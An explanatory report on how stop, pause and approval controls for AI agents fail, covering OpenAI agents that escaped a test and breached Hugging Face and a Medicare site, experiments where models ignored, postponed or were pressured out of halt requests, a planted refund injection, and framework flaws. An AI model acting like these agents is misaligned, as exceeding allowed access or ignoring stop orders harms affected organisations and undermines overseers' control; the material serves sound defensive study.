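| 13 July, 00:54 | Last event in the timeline that concerns Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active test runs |
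| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that connects its agents with the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more copy of a model from the same family |

Measured from the disclosure on 11 July, detection took 8 days and 7 hours, and responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later. Detection accounts for 97% of that total. Even this understates the delay in detection, because the alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face until the next day. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

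The time divides differently if the count starts in June. The alert of 27 June came within about a day of the agents' break-in on the internal server, and responders correctly linked it to the test but decided against a stop. The three-week delay that followed was in the decision.

A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI interrupted its tests a week later and the agents still got out. It rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. A stop protects people only until the work restarts, and OpenAI restarted it without understanding what the agents had been doing. An internal team had noticed the agents' message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, but in early July the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders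 responsible for detection and response.

OpenAI lists eight events between the alert and the first stops on 19 July. In the last, at 17:34, an agent solved the test problem, three minutes before responders began ending the runs. The 5 hours and 34 minutes include both the investigation and the decision to stop, and OpenAI doesn't give separate times for them.

The end of the stop is also hard to date. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family was shut down. On 29 July they found one more copy, which was receiving little traffic. OpenAI doesn't link this copy to any harm, but under a strict definition the stop was incomplete until then, ten days after it began.

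### An alarm in a daily inbox

The breach of an Australian government website is a case in which the alarm had to be relayed. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent gained access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in Europe and America.

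OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after that. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, but in Australian time the interval is just under 83 days. The agency's own systems hadn't raised an alarm either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

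The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. With polling every 24 hours, a message should wait 12 hours on average and 24 at most. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday, and nobody noticed it until 2.12 p.m. on Friday, 35 and a half hours later. The 24-hour maximum holds only if every check finds all the waiting messages. Tom's Hardware reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the inbox also attracted hoaxes, and these make a genuine warning easier to overlook.

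After the weekend, staff began to validate the report on Monday, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday and took the site offline at 6 p.m. that day, a little over four days after they had first seen the email. They had to weigh the loss of a public service against a problem they rated as low-impact, so some delay is understandable. By then there was probably no agent left to stop, since OpenAI had found no evidence of continuing access, but closing the site protected it against future intruders.

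### How long people take to decide

Response times in the 2026 incidents include five and a half hours from alert to first stop at OpenAI, and four days from reading an email to closing a website in Australia. These don't show how long people usually take, because newspapers and investigators write about the cases that went badly, while quick stops, such as a supervisor cancelling a bad refund in ten seconds, leave no public record.

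OpenAI has since set a time limit for its own staff. Programs that monitor the agents' written reasoning should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Previously, a run continued unless somebody was convinced that it should stop.

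On 19 July the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 if the alert counted as severe and reached the right people at once. All eight later events came after that time, the earliest at 14:43. But software can still do a lot in 30 minutes. An agent that produces one effect every ten seconds would produce 180, and fifty such agents would produce 9,000.

A program could decide faster, and Axios reports that OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. But if a monitor wrongly flags one run in a million, an automatic stop would interrupt useful work a thousand times in a billion runs. That may be acceptable for a test, which staff can repeat, but it is harder to accept for a system halfway through paying a company's wages.

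OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With that much warning, even a slow decision could have come in time, but the alert of 27 June had given staff two weeks and the breach still happened. OpenAI also made this judgement about its own system after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Greenblatt makes clear that the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research didn't examine how well the safeguards worked or whether the planned remedies were adequate.

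### When a faster button would have changed nothing

In both incidents, detection and decision took days or weeks, while the broker's delivery took seconds. Most products sold as kill switches deal with delivery and enforcement. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account and block the credentials an agent needs. According to Axios, the company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That would be useful if true, but somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order.

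A stop button that worked instantly would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June the people who could have stopped the runs decided not to, and the next alert that led to a stop came on 19 July, more than six days after the last recorded activity at Hugging Face. The button would not have prevented the Medicare access either, because OpenAI learned of it from old records. Nor would it help in cases that a monitor never catches.

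The button's speed starts to matter once an automatic alarm can trigger it directly. If the fraud check and the decision together take 0.1 seconds, the broker's average delivery delay of 2.6 seconds makes up 96% of the time until new requests are refused. Fifty agents would commit 13 effects during that delay, and checking afresh on each request instead of polling would prevent nearly all of them. If the pipeline still waits for a person to read an email, the same change would save 2.5 seconds out of several days.

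## Does an AI agent stop when it is told to?

Many stop orders reach an agent as text. A supervisor types "stop" into the conversation, or a server adds a notice to a command's output, and the model is supposed to obey. The order has no effect until the model next reads its input, and whether the agent then stops depends on what the model writes.

A model works in turns. In each turn it reads the conversation, including the results of earlier tool calls, and writes a reply that may contain new tool calls. It can't read anything that arrives during the turn or while it waits for a tool. In the refund example, the model wrote the call for the $80 refund at 10:00:05.0. If the supervisor typed "stop" at 10:00:05.5, the model would read it only after the refund tool had returned, when the refund had already committed. The message could at most prevent the email, and not even that if the model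 had requested both actions in the same turn.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt agents, lists the model as one of at least six places where someone could halt an agentic system. It notes that instructions the model has already issued may still run after the model is halted.

### A server check that ran to the end

In the single-author preprint *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often agents obey a written instruction to stop mid-task. Munirathinam proposes the Recuse Signal, a standard notice that a server can show to an agent, much as websites use a robots.txt file to ask automated crawlers to stay away. One version, called halt, tells a running agent to issue no further commands, report what it has done and why it stopped, and return control to its operator.

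Munirathinam gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the harmless job of logging in to a server, checking its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and writing a summary. The halt came after the agent's first or second command. In 20 runs it appeared at the end of the command's output, and in another 20 it came as a message in the conversation. A further 20 runs had no halt, and all 20 finished the job.

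None of the 40 agents stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average. The job has four steps, so three remain after the first command and two after the second, which also averages 2.5. The halt doesn't seem to have shortened the work.

None of the 20 agents mentioned the halt when it came in the command output, but all 20 did when it came in the conversation. The agents that mentioned it typically ran the remaining commands, wrote the summary and only then noted that someone had asked them to stop. For these two models, a more visible halt improved the final report but didn't prevent any commands from running.

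These commands only read information, so the overshoot was zero under the definitions used here. Munirathinam concedes that an agent may be winding down rather than defying the halt if it finishes two lookups and then reports the halt, but counts either behavior as a failure because the standard requires an immediate stop. The experiment can't show whether the same agents would have been more careful if the next command had been a payment.

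The result also varies by model. On the same server, when the halt appeared in the command output after the second command, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, or 80% (95% confidence interval, 56% to 94%). GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini finished the job in all ten runs without a halt, so it wasn't just quitting early.

Munirathinam concludes that written requests work less well on an agent mid-task than at login. That fits GPT-4o-mini, which withdrew in all 20 runs when the login notice told it to stay out. Gemini withdrew at login in only 11 of 20 runs but stopped mid-task in 16, though with so few runs that difference could be chance.

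### A program that ends the loop

The alternative is to enforce the halt outside the model. Munirathinam wrote an interceptor that scans every tool result for the halt notice and ends the agent's loop before the model's next turn. On a simulated task with six models, it stopped all 120 runs with no further actions. Without it, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%) after receiving the halt on the same task, and carried out 195 further actions in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those 28 stops. The other five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 runs.

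The program recognised the notice 120 times out of 120 and raised no false alarm in 60 runs without a halt. This result doesn't measure how agents behave, because the design gives them no chance to disobey. The interceptor controls only the loop around the model, so it can't stop an action that the agent has started elsewhere. It also acts on notices in tool output, so anyone who can plant one in a file that the agent reads could shut the agent down.

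### Newer models usually stop

The three models in the mid-task server test were old by December 2026, since OpenAI released two of them in 2024 and Google released the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 2025. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven much newer models. They cut off recordings of agents at work at chosen points, inserted a stop request and recorded what the model wrote next. The recordings came from 50 tasks in each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from 50 sessions with real developers in SWE-chat. The design called for testing each model with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 responses.

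The agent started with instructions for answering a stop request. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from the trusted operator.

The models stopped in 96.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 90.3% on Terminal-Bench and 96.7% on SWE-chat. They failed to comply, by postponing, refusing or continuing to issue commands, in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% respectively. The remaining replies contained neither a valid stop nor any recognisable work. Biyani and colleagues use the failure rate as their main measure, but the stop rate also matters to operators. Anthropic's Fable 5 never failed to comply on Terminal-Bench, but it stopped in only 93.9% of responses. A reply with neither a stop nor any work does no harm by itself, but if the harness re-prompts the agent, the agent gets another turn.

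Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which the request arrived as plain text, with no trusted operator named, no signature and no way to check who had sent it. In a third test, they hid a stop request in data that the agent read during its task, such as a spreadsheet or a code file. There the agent should carry on, because a stranger could have written the request. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

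| Model | Stopped, signed request | Failed to comply, signed request | Failed to comply, plain text | Wrongly stopped by planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
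| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |

When a stop request is plain text, most models that readily obey the operator also obey a stranger. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4% of plain requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 planted ones. Fable 5 and Qwen resisted almost all planted requests but ignored many real ones. In the Recuse results, an agent that ignores a halt in its tool output may therefore be handling unexpected instructions in data the way its developers want.

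A signature should resolve the conflict, and six of the seven models complied more often in the signed test. But that test also gave the agents instructions and a fixed way to register a stop, so the signature may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell from 3.7% to 0.3%, even though it completed the signature check in only 6.9% of its Terminal-Bench responses.

A valid signature does not guarantee a stop either. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some agents said they wanted to finish or submit their work first. When the request in those sessions was simply to stop now, almost half of the failures came from agents that accepted the order but chose the command for postponing it.

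Compliance also depends on the reason the request gives. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 2.3% of signed requests that said the task had been cancelled, but with 27.5% of those that cited an emergency elsewhere in the company. Across all seven models, cancellation requests had the lowest failure rate in every setting, perhaps because cancellation removes the reason for finishing. Plain-text requests that cited a nearly exhausted budget failed most often, in 31% of Terminal-Bench responses. Kimi K3 answered one of them with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Sending the model a message is therefore a poor way for a company to cap its spending.

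These rates all come from replayed recordings in which no command ran, so they measure what a model writes in reply, not whether a live system stopped. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their scores averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks. The developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use.

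An agent that stops reliably in one setting may not do so in another. On SWE-bench, Grok 4.6 complied, or at least did no further work, in all 3,000 signed tests and all 300 plain-text tests. On Terminal-Bench, it failed to comply with 7.3% of plain-text requests. In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise says of its own alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

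### When someone urges the agent to continue

Later messages may also press an agent to ignore a written stop. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in simulated workplaces for 16 classes of risk. One class is "interruption failure", in which an agent doesn't reliably accept, prioritise or respond to an interruption. In these scenarios, somebody has ordered a stop, a pause or a manual review before a pending operation, for example at a medication dispenser or in a warehouse. Another model then plays a user who presses the agent to carry on, for up to four turns. The agent fails if it acknowledges the pause but keeps working.

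The agents failed in 12.3% of runs on average, based on the scores from one of the models used to judge the results. Llama-3.3-70B raises that average with a failure rate of 91.0%, while the other eleven average about 5%. GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had no failures.

GPT-4o-mini failed in only 7.5% of these runs, but it never stopped during the server check. This may be because Jia and colleagues gave the agents tools for pausing and holding work, and built each scenario around whether to continue. In the server check, the halt interrupted an agent that was busy with something else. A company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model stops when told to, depending on which test it ran.

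The exact percentages call for some caution because the two judge models disagreed on how often agents resisted or delayed corrections. Llama-4-Maverick, which produced these figures, found this in 84.7% of runs, while GPT-5.4, the main judge, ranked it among the less frequent failures. Both judges placed interruption failure at the lower end.

Jia and colleagues examined four interruption failures in detail. In all four, the agent did nothing unsafe in its first two turns but gave in later under repeated pressure. Four cases are very few, but they illustrate a weakness of a stop that exists only as text, because the model weighs it again against all later input. Jia and colleagues suggest an "interrupt latch" that disables the tools for continuing, so the agent cannot continue even if the model is persuaded to.

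### Where a written stop is still useful

An agent can't explain what it has done if a program ends its loop. Suppose the shop's harness shuts down the refund agent after it has sent the refund but before it has sent the email. Whoever takes over has to work out from the logs whether the customer has the money. An agent that obeys a written halt could tell them in one sentence. The Recuse standard also lets the agent complete the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, such as closing a half-edited record.

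The shop can have both if it first blocks every tool that has an effect and then asks the agent for a report. If the agent ignores the request, the shop gets no report but loses no more money. If the shop asks for the report first, the agent may use its remaining turns to finish the job, as the OpenAI models did. The report is only the agent's own account, so someone still has to compare it with the payment company's records.

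A written notice is also useful to people who don't control the agent's harness. A server's owner can usually cut off a visiting agent, but the agent then sees only a failed connection and may try another way in. With a notice, the owner can ask the agent to leave and have a log of when they asked. Munirathinam recommends using a notice this way, as a first request backed by enforcement.

A message is defensible as the only way to stop an agent if the agent can do nothing worse than look things up. But if the agent can move money, even the best rates leave a risk that it won't stop. If each of fifty agents stops with a probability of 99.7%, independently of the others, the chance that all fifty stop is 0.997^50, or about 86%. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because fifty copies of one model may well all ignore the same badly worded order.

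## Do pause, cancel and timeout functions hold back the next action?

Many agent frameworks, the software libraries on which developers build a harness, can pause a run until a person approves an action, cancel a run, or end it after a time limit. These controls sit outside the model, so a company that uses them doesn't have to rely on the model obeying a stop request. Khan tested them in six open-source frameworks for his July 2026 preprint, *Stop Means Stop*. None met all four of his conditions for a working stop: no effect that needs approval happens during the pause (B1), a rejected effect never happens (B2), no effect repeats when the run resumes (B3), and no effect follows a reported cancellation or timeout (B4).

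The frameworks' documentation gives developers some reason to expect that a pause will hold back the next action. The *Human-in-the-loop* page from LangChain, the company that develops the framework LangGraph, describes an interrupt that "halts execution" while a person decides. OpenAI tells developers that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it", and its own *Human-in-the-loop* page for its Python toolkit also describes approval as a way to pause the agent's execution.

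A pause can also mean that one action waits while everything else continues. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for agents in company software that does this deliberately. When an action needs approval, the agent receives a notice that the request is pending and can work on other tasks, so one risky action doesn't hold up the whole session. Such a system is working as designed if it sends an email while a refund is waiting. Khan calls his findings mismatches between what developers expect and what the software does, and he leaves it to the maintainers to judge which are bugs.

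### What the six frameworks did

In Khan's basic tests, a script rather than a model supplies the tool calls, so the outcome depends only on how the framework handles them. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments, and the LangGraph results also held across two releases. The versions tested included LangGraph 1.2.7, its JavaScript counterpart LangGraph.js 1.4.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1.

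| Framework | Parallel action runs while approval is pending | Effect repeats on resume | Cancelled tool finishes anyway | Timed-out tool finishes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Only in a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Only in a worker thread | Yes |
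| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Only in a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No built-in approval before a tool runs | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the timeout error comes only afterward |

Some frameworks already prevent these failures (the cells marked "No"), but every framework with a built-in approval function failed the parallel test.

CrewAI's built-in option for human input asks for feedback after the tool has run, so Khan left it out of the approval results. A user in the CrewAI forum thread *Human verification before tool execution* switched the option on to get approval before a tool ran, but the agent ran the tool first and then waited for input.

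Developers who use CrewAI can still build a gate themselves. CrewAI documents a hook that runs before each tool call and blocks the call if it returns "False", and lists a "Human Approval Gate" among the common uses of such hooks. Khan tested ready-made approval functions, so his results don't show how well a gate like this would work. *Airlock* also records that some errors in the hook let the call go ahead, and the developer would have to deal with this.

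### An email leaves while the refund waits

If the support agent requests the refund and the confirmation email in the same turn, and the shop has marked only the refund as needing approval, the framework sends the email while the refund waits.

When the supervisor then rejects the request, it is too late to stop the email. Khan counts this as a second failure that follows from the first. Whether it breaks B2 depends on what the supervisor was rejecting. If she meant only the refund, B2 holds, because the refund never happens. If she thought she was deciding on the whole reply to the customer, B2 is broken, because half of the reply had gone out before she saw the request.

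LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, which it calls supersteps. In each round, it runs in parallel all the steps that are ready. If one step pauses for approval, the others in that round still run to the end. LangGraph then starts no further rounds until somebody decides.

Khan tested whether this explanation holds beyond a few hand-written examples by generating 1,000 random workflows and running them in LangGraph. Each workflow had three to eight steps, with one approval request at a random place and one to three effects. The other steps were all lookups.

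| Position of the effect | Example in the shop | Effects that ran during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same round as the approval request | The email starts alongside the request to approve the refund | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later round | A satisfaction survey follows the email | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval request, on the same branch | The refund follows its own approval request | 0 of 363 |

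The approval request held back the refund every time, but it did not hold back steps running in parallel with it. A developer who doesn't know this may put the email and the refund on parallel branches, because neither needs the other's result. Placing the email after the refund avoids the problem but makes the reply slightly slower.

All 1,000 workflows ran in LangGraph and were trees in which no step waits for two earlier ones. Khan tested the other frameworks only with small hand-built examples, because they schedule work differently. LlamaIndex Workflows, for example, passes events between steps, and OpenAI's toolkit runs all the tool calls from one model turn in parallel.

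LangGraph cancels all the other steps still running in a round when one fails with an ordinary error, according to an answer to the user gui in *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum. LangGraph's interrupt function, which developers use to ask for approval, doesn't cancel the other steps. Gui wanted a failed security check to stop an agent running in parallel, and an error does that. An error is less useful for approvals, where the run has to continue afterward.

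LangChain also offers a ready-made approval component for agents. According to its reference page, the component acts after the model has finished its turn and before the tools run, and it combines several actions that need approval into a single request. A pause at that point should hold the email as well as the refund. But the same page describes tools that don't need approval as running "immediately without interruption", which suggests that the email would go out without waiting. Khan's LangGraph tests placed the approval request and the effect in parallel branches of a workflow, so they don't settle how this component behaves. A developer who relies on it should test a refund and an email together before release.

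The simplest precaution is to require approval for the email too, but this needs some care in OpenAI's toolkit because developers can settle requests one at a time. According to OpenAI, calls that a person has already decided can continue while others remain pending. A supervisor who approves the harmless-looking email first and leaves the refund for later has promised the customer a refund before approving it.

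### A faster supervisor doesn't help

With an ordinary stop, less time spent deciding means fewer effects get through. Khan tested whether the same is true in LangGraph with pauses of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, running each 20 times. The parallel effect happened in all 100 runs. A similar test in LlamaIndex Workflows gave the same result at every length.

Two seconds is short for a human decision, but the run with no pause is the most informative. LangGraph finishes the whole round before it returns control to the shop's application, so the application can't show the supervisor a request until after the email has gone. In stop-latency terms, the overshoot would still be one email even if *D* were zero from the moment she sees the request.

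This also means that staff training, a better alarm or a busier rota of reviewers can't fix the problem. A fix has to change the order of events in the software, as Khan's external gate does.

### A refund happens twice

A different failure occurs when a step acts before it pauses for approval. Suppose one step refunds the customer's $80 and then pauses for the supervisor to decide whether to add a $20 voucher. When she approves the voucher, LangGraph runs the step again from its beginning, and the customer receives a second $80.

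Khan reproduced this in LangGraph and LangGraph.js, which share a design. LangGraph's documentation describes the restart, so a developer who reads it carefully can avoid the problem. The supervisor who approved the voucher has no such warning and no reason to think her click would repeat a payment.

LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's toolkit didn't repeat the effect because they save the results of completed work and reuse them when they resume. In LangGraph, putting each effect in a separate step also seems to help. In the 1,000 random workflows, the approval step ran again every time, but the effects were in other steps, and each completed effect happened exactly once.

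Repeats can also follow a crash. LangGraph regularly saves its progress in checkpoints so that it can recover. LangChain documents a "sync" setting that should be the safest because it writes every checkpoint before the next step starts. Khan reported to the maintainers that a step's results and the checkpoint that replaces the old one are written to disk in no fixed order, so a crash at the wrong moment can keep LangGraph from detecting that the step has finished. When the crash came at exactly the same point on two machines, one repeated the step and its effects while the other recovered correctly, so a recovery test on the second machine alone would have missed the flaw.

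### A cancelled refund goes through

Whether the supervisor can stop a refund by cancelling the run depends on how the developer wrote the refund tool. Some tools are asynchronous functions, which regularly return control to the framework and can be stopped at those points. Others block until they finish, so the framework runs them in a separate worker thread. Cancelling the run then ends the wait for the thread's result, but the thread keeps running and submits the refund.

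In the Python versions of LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's toolkit, an asynchronous tool stopped cleanly, but the same tool in a worker thread still produced its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. In LangGraph.js, even the asynchronous tool finished, because JavaScript can't interrupt an asynchronous function from outside. In each case, the supervisor sees the run marked as cancelled, and nothing on her screen shows which kind of tool was running.

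A stop must also handle approval requests that are still open. The harness that Joshi tested withdraws them, which prevents anyone from approving an action for a run that no longer exists. But the message it sends to the model is "denied, do not retry", even though nobody denied the request. If the shop later continues the conversation, the agent may treat a valid refund as one that the supervisor turned down.

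Timeouts can mislead staff into a more expensive mistake, such as refunding a customer twice. Suppose the refund tool needs eight seconds and the shop allows five. In LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework, the caller can receive a timeout after five seconds while the tool keeps running and pays the customer at eight. An employee who thinks the timeout means the refund failed may issue it again.

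The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program, as a developer would have to. CrewAI has a time limit, but it reports the timeout only after the tool has finished. The shop's program would wait the full eight seconds, by which time the refund would have gone through. This technically satisfies B4 because nothing happens after the report, but the time limit would not have prevented the refund.

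OpenAI's toolkit has the most sensible approach to timeouts. It ends asynchronous tools cleanly when time runs out, and raises an error if a developer tries to set a time limit on a blocking tool. The error appears while the developer is building the agent, so they can rewrite the tool before it handles any money.

### How often models trigger the problem

A parallel action can take effect despite a stop only if the developer designed the workflow to run actions in parallel or the model requests several tool calls in one turn.

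Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one sensitive tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran each task 100 times on each of five models from different families. Among the runs that used the sensitive tool, GPT-4o requested it together with a lookup in 14%, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2% and DeepSeek V4-flash in none. The rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of one cleanup task. Claude never combined them in that task but did in 34 runs of a transfer task.

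The service a developer uses to reach a model can also affect the result. When Khan used a shared routing service, Llama combined the calls in almost no runs. It still made only one call at a time after he removed the sensitive tool, which left no reason for caution. Through another provider, Llama combined the calls in 90% of the runs of the cleanup task that used the sensitive tool. A test through the first service would have made Llama look careful, when the service was probably preventing it from combining calls.

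Khan tested this more directly by connecting four models to LangGraph and running the three tasks that had caused the most trouble. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), the sensitive action happened while approval was pending.

| Model | Runs | Sensitive action happened during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 (9%) |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 300 | 0 |

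Whenever a model combined the calls, the action went through. With GPT-4o, the same happened in 121 of 300 runs in LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 in LangGraph.js. No actions went through in any of these tests when Khan routed them through his external gate.

The 18% is how often these models set off the fault on tasks chosen to provoke it, in a workflow that had the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on the other. It is not an estimate of how often pending refunds go out in real shops. If the action had come after the request on the same branch, LangGraph would have held it, as it did 363 times out of 363 in the random workflows. The models had also combined the sensitive action with a lookup. In a shop that attaches the approval to the refund itself, the lookup would run harmlessly while the refund waited.

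Khan ran a related test in which a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside some lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 cases, the refund happened during the pause. The workflow had the same layout, so the same caution applies, but the test shows that an attacker can get some models to make parallel calls they would rarely make on their own.

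Evidence from τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, is more reassuring. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools. About one in seven contained several calls, mostly lookups. None of the 71 sets of calls that included a sensitive action also included a lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then make changes one at a time.

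GPT-4o was less consistent about this than Claude. In 9 of its 52 sets with a sensitive action, it requested two or more changes at once, which Claude never did. These cases matter more than the ones with lookups, because both actions affect the outside world and requiring approval for one doesn't hold back the other. Khan then gave GPT-4o five jobs that each consist of two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and it requested both in the same turn in all 500 runs.

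Refunding a customer and telling them about it is a job of the same kind, so the average τ-bench score is little reassurance for a shop. Such jobs are also common in the benchmark, where the reference solutions need at least two changes in 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though, and newer models may divide up the work differently.

The agent that comes with τ-bench avoids the question by keeping only the first tool call of each turn. That's crude, but a shop with few customers could accept the extra model turns.

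### Public reports and what the maintainers have done

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports by other people, for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex, that directly show a pause or stop failing. Six concern work that repeats on resume, five concern parallel approval requests and two concern cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it or it had timed out, which matches Khan's own result for that framework.

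None of the 13 reports describes a parallel action that ran while somebody was deciding. The five reports on parallel requests are about software that loses track of which answer belongs to which request. The lack of reports of such an action could mean that the failure is rare, or that people don't notice it. A supervisor who rejects a refund, for example, may never learn that the email went out first, or may blame the email tool. Nobody knows how many runs took place without a report, so the 13 reports can't be turned into a rate.

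The maintainers of LangGraph know about part of the problem. They closed three bugs in the handling of parallel approval requests in January 2026 and have merged a partial fix for single requests. A step with two pending requests runs again after a person has answered only one of them, and the maintainers' own issue about this was still open as a proposed improvement in July 2026. By then, several developers had also reproduced the crash problem with the "sync" setting on different operating systems, and there were three proposals to fix it.

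Those reproductions are the best independent support for any of Khan's framework results, but they cover only repeated effects in LangGraph. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the whole comparison. Maintainers can change any of this in a new release, so a developer should treat the table of six frameworks as a list of behaviors to test in the installed version.

### Would a more robust workflow engine help?

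Some companies run long processes on a durable-execution engine such as Temporal, which records every completed action so that a process can survive crashes and continue days later. Temporal's sample project *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* shows an agent that can wait indefinitely for approval without using computing resources. The decision arrives as a message called a Signal. Khan also ran his tests on Temporal, with automatic retries switched off so that they couldn't cause repeats.

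Temporal prevented the double refund. Khan let an effect happen before the approval request, shut down the program running the process, and had a new one replay the whole history. The effect still happened only once, because Temporal reused the recorded result.

Temporal's approval step didn't hold back an action on a parallel branch. The action went through while the process's status was still "awaiting a decision", and a later rejection didn't change that. Khan doesn't count this as a broken promise, because Temporal's documentation doesn't say that a pending approval will hold back other branches. A company that moves to Temporal for its approvals would still have to arrange for the email to wait.

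Cancellation stopped a tool only if the tool sent heartbeats, the regular progress messages through which a Temporal tool receives cancellations. A tool that sent them stopped without producing its effect. An otherwise identical tool without them finished after the caller had seen the cancellation, and a tool that ran past its time limit also produced its effect after the timeout was reported. Temporal also documents this behavior. The shop therefore has to add heartbeats to every tool that moves money, and it may not notice a missed one until someone tries to cancel that tool.

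## How can a system ensure that no action runs before the decision?

Khan repaired the frameworks' failures with a gate called SoundGate, which runs as a separate program outside the framework. A few lines of code, called a wrapper, surround each tool that has an effect. When the agent requests the $80 refund, the wrapper sends the request to the gate and calls the payment company only if the gate returns "release". The code that sends the money therefore can't run before the decision, whether the decision takes two seconds or two days.

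Khan tried this with a real web request. One branch of a LangGraph workflow asked for approval while a parallel branch sent a message to a web server. Without the gate, the message arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection. A script issued that rejection, and a person would probably have taken longer. With the gate, the server received nothing.

### Three ways to treat parallel actions

Khan argues that a framework has only three options when an approval request and another action share a step. The argument rests on two assumptions:

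- Branches of the same step can run at the same time, and each can commit its effects independently.
- An approval request pauses only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the step has returned control to the surrounding application.

Suppose the refund waits for approval on one branch while the email runs on another. The email can reach its commit point before the supervisor decides, because she can't decide until the step is over. If nothing delays the email, it is sent while the refund is still waiting. If the step's own schedule delays it, the framework is running effects one at a time, and every branch with an effect has to wait for the approval. If something outside that schedule delays it, the email is waiting at an admission point, a component that every effect must pass through before it commits.

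Khan doesn't present this argument as an impossibility theorem, and it isn't one. Running effects one at a time is a good design for a team that can accept slower replies. A framework could also build an admission point into its own code. The argument doesn't apply to a framework that collects every approval before it starts any tool in the step, because that violates the second assumption.

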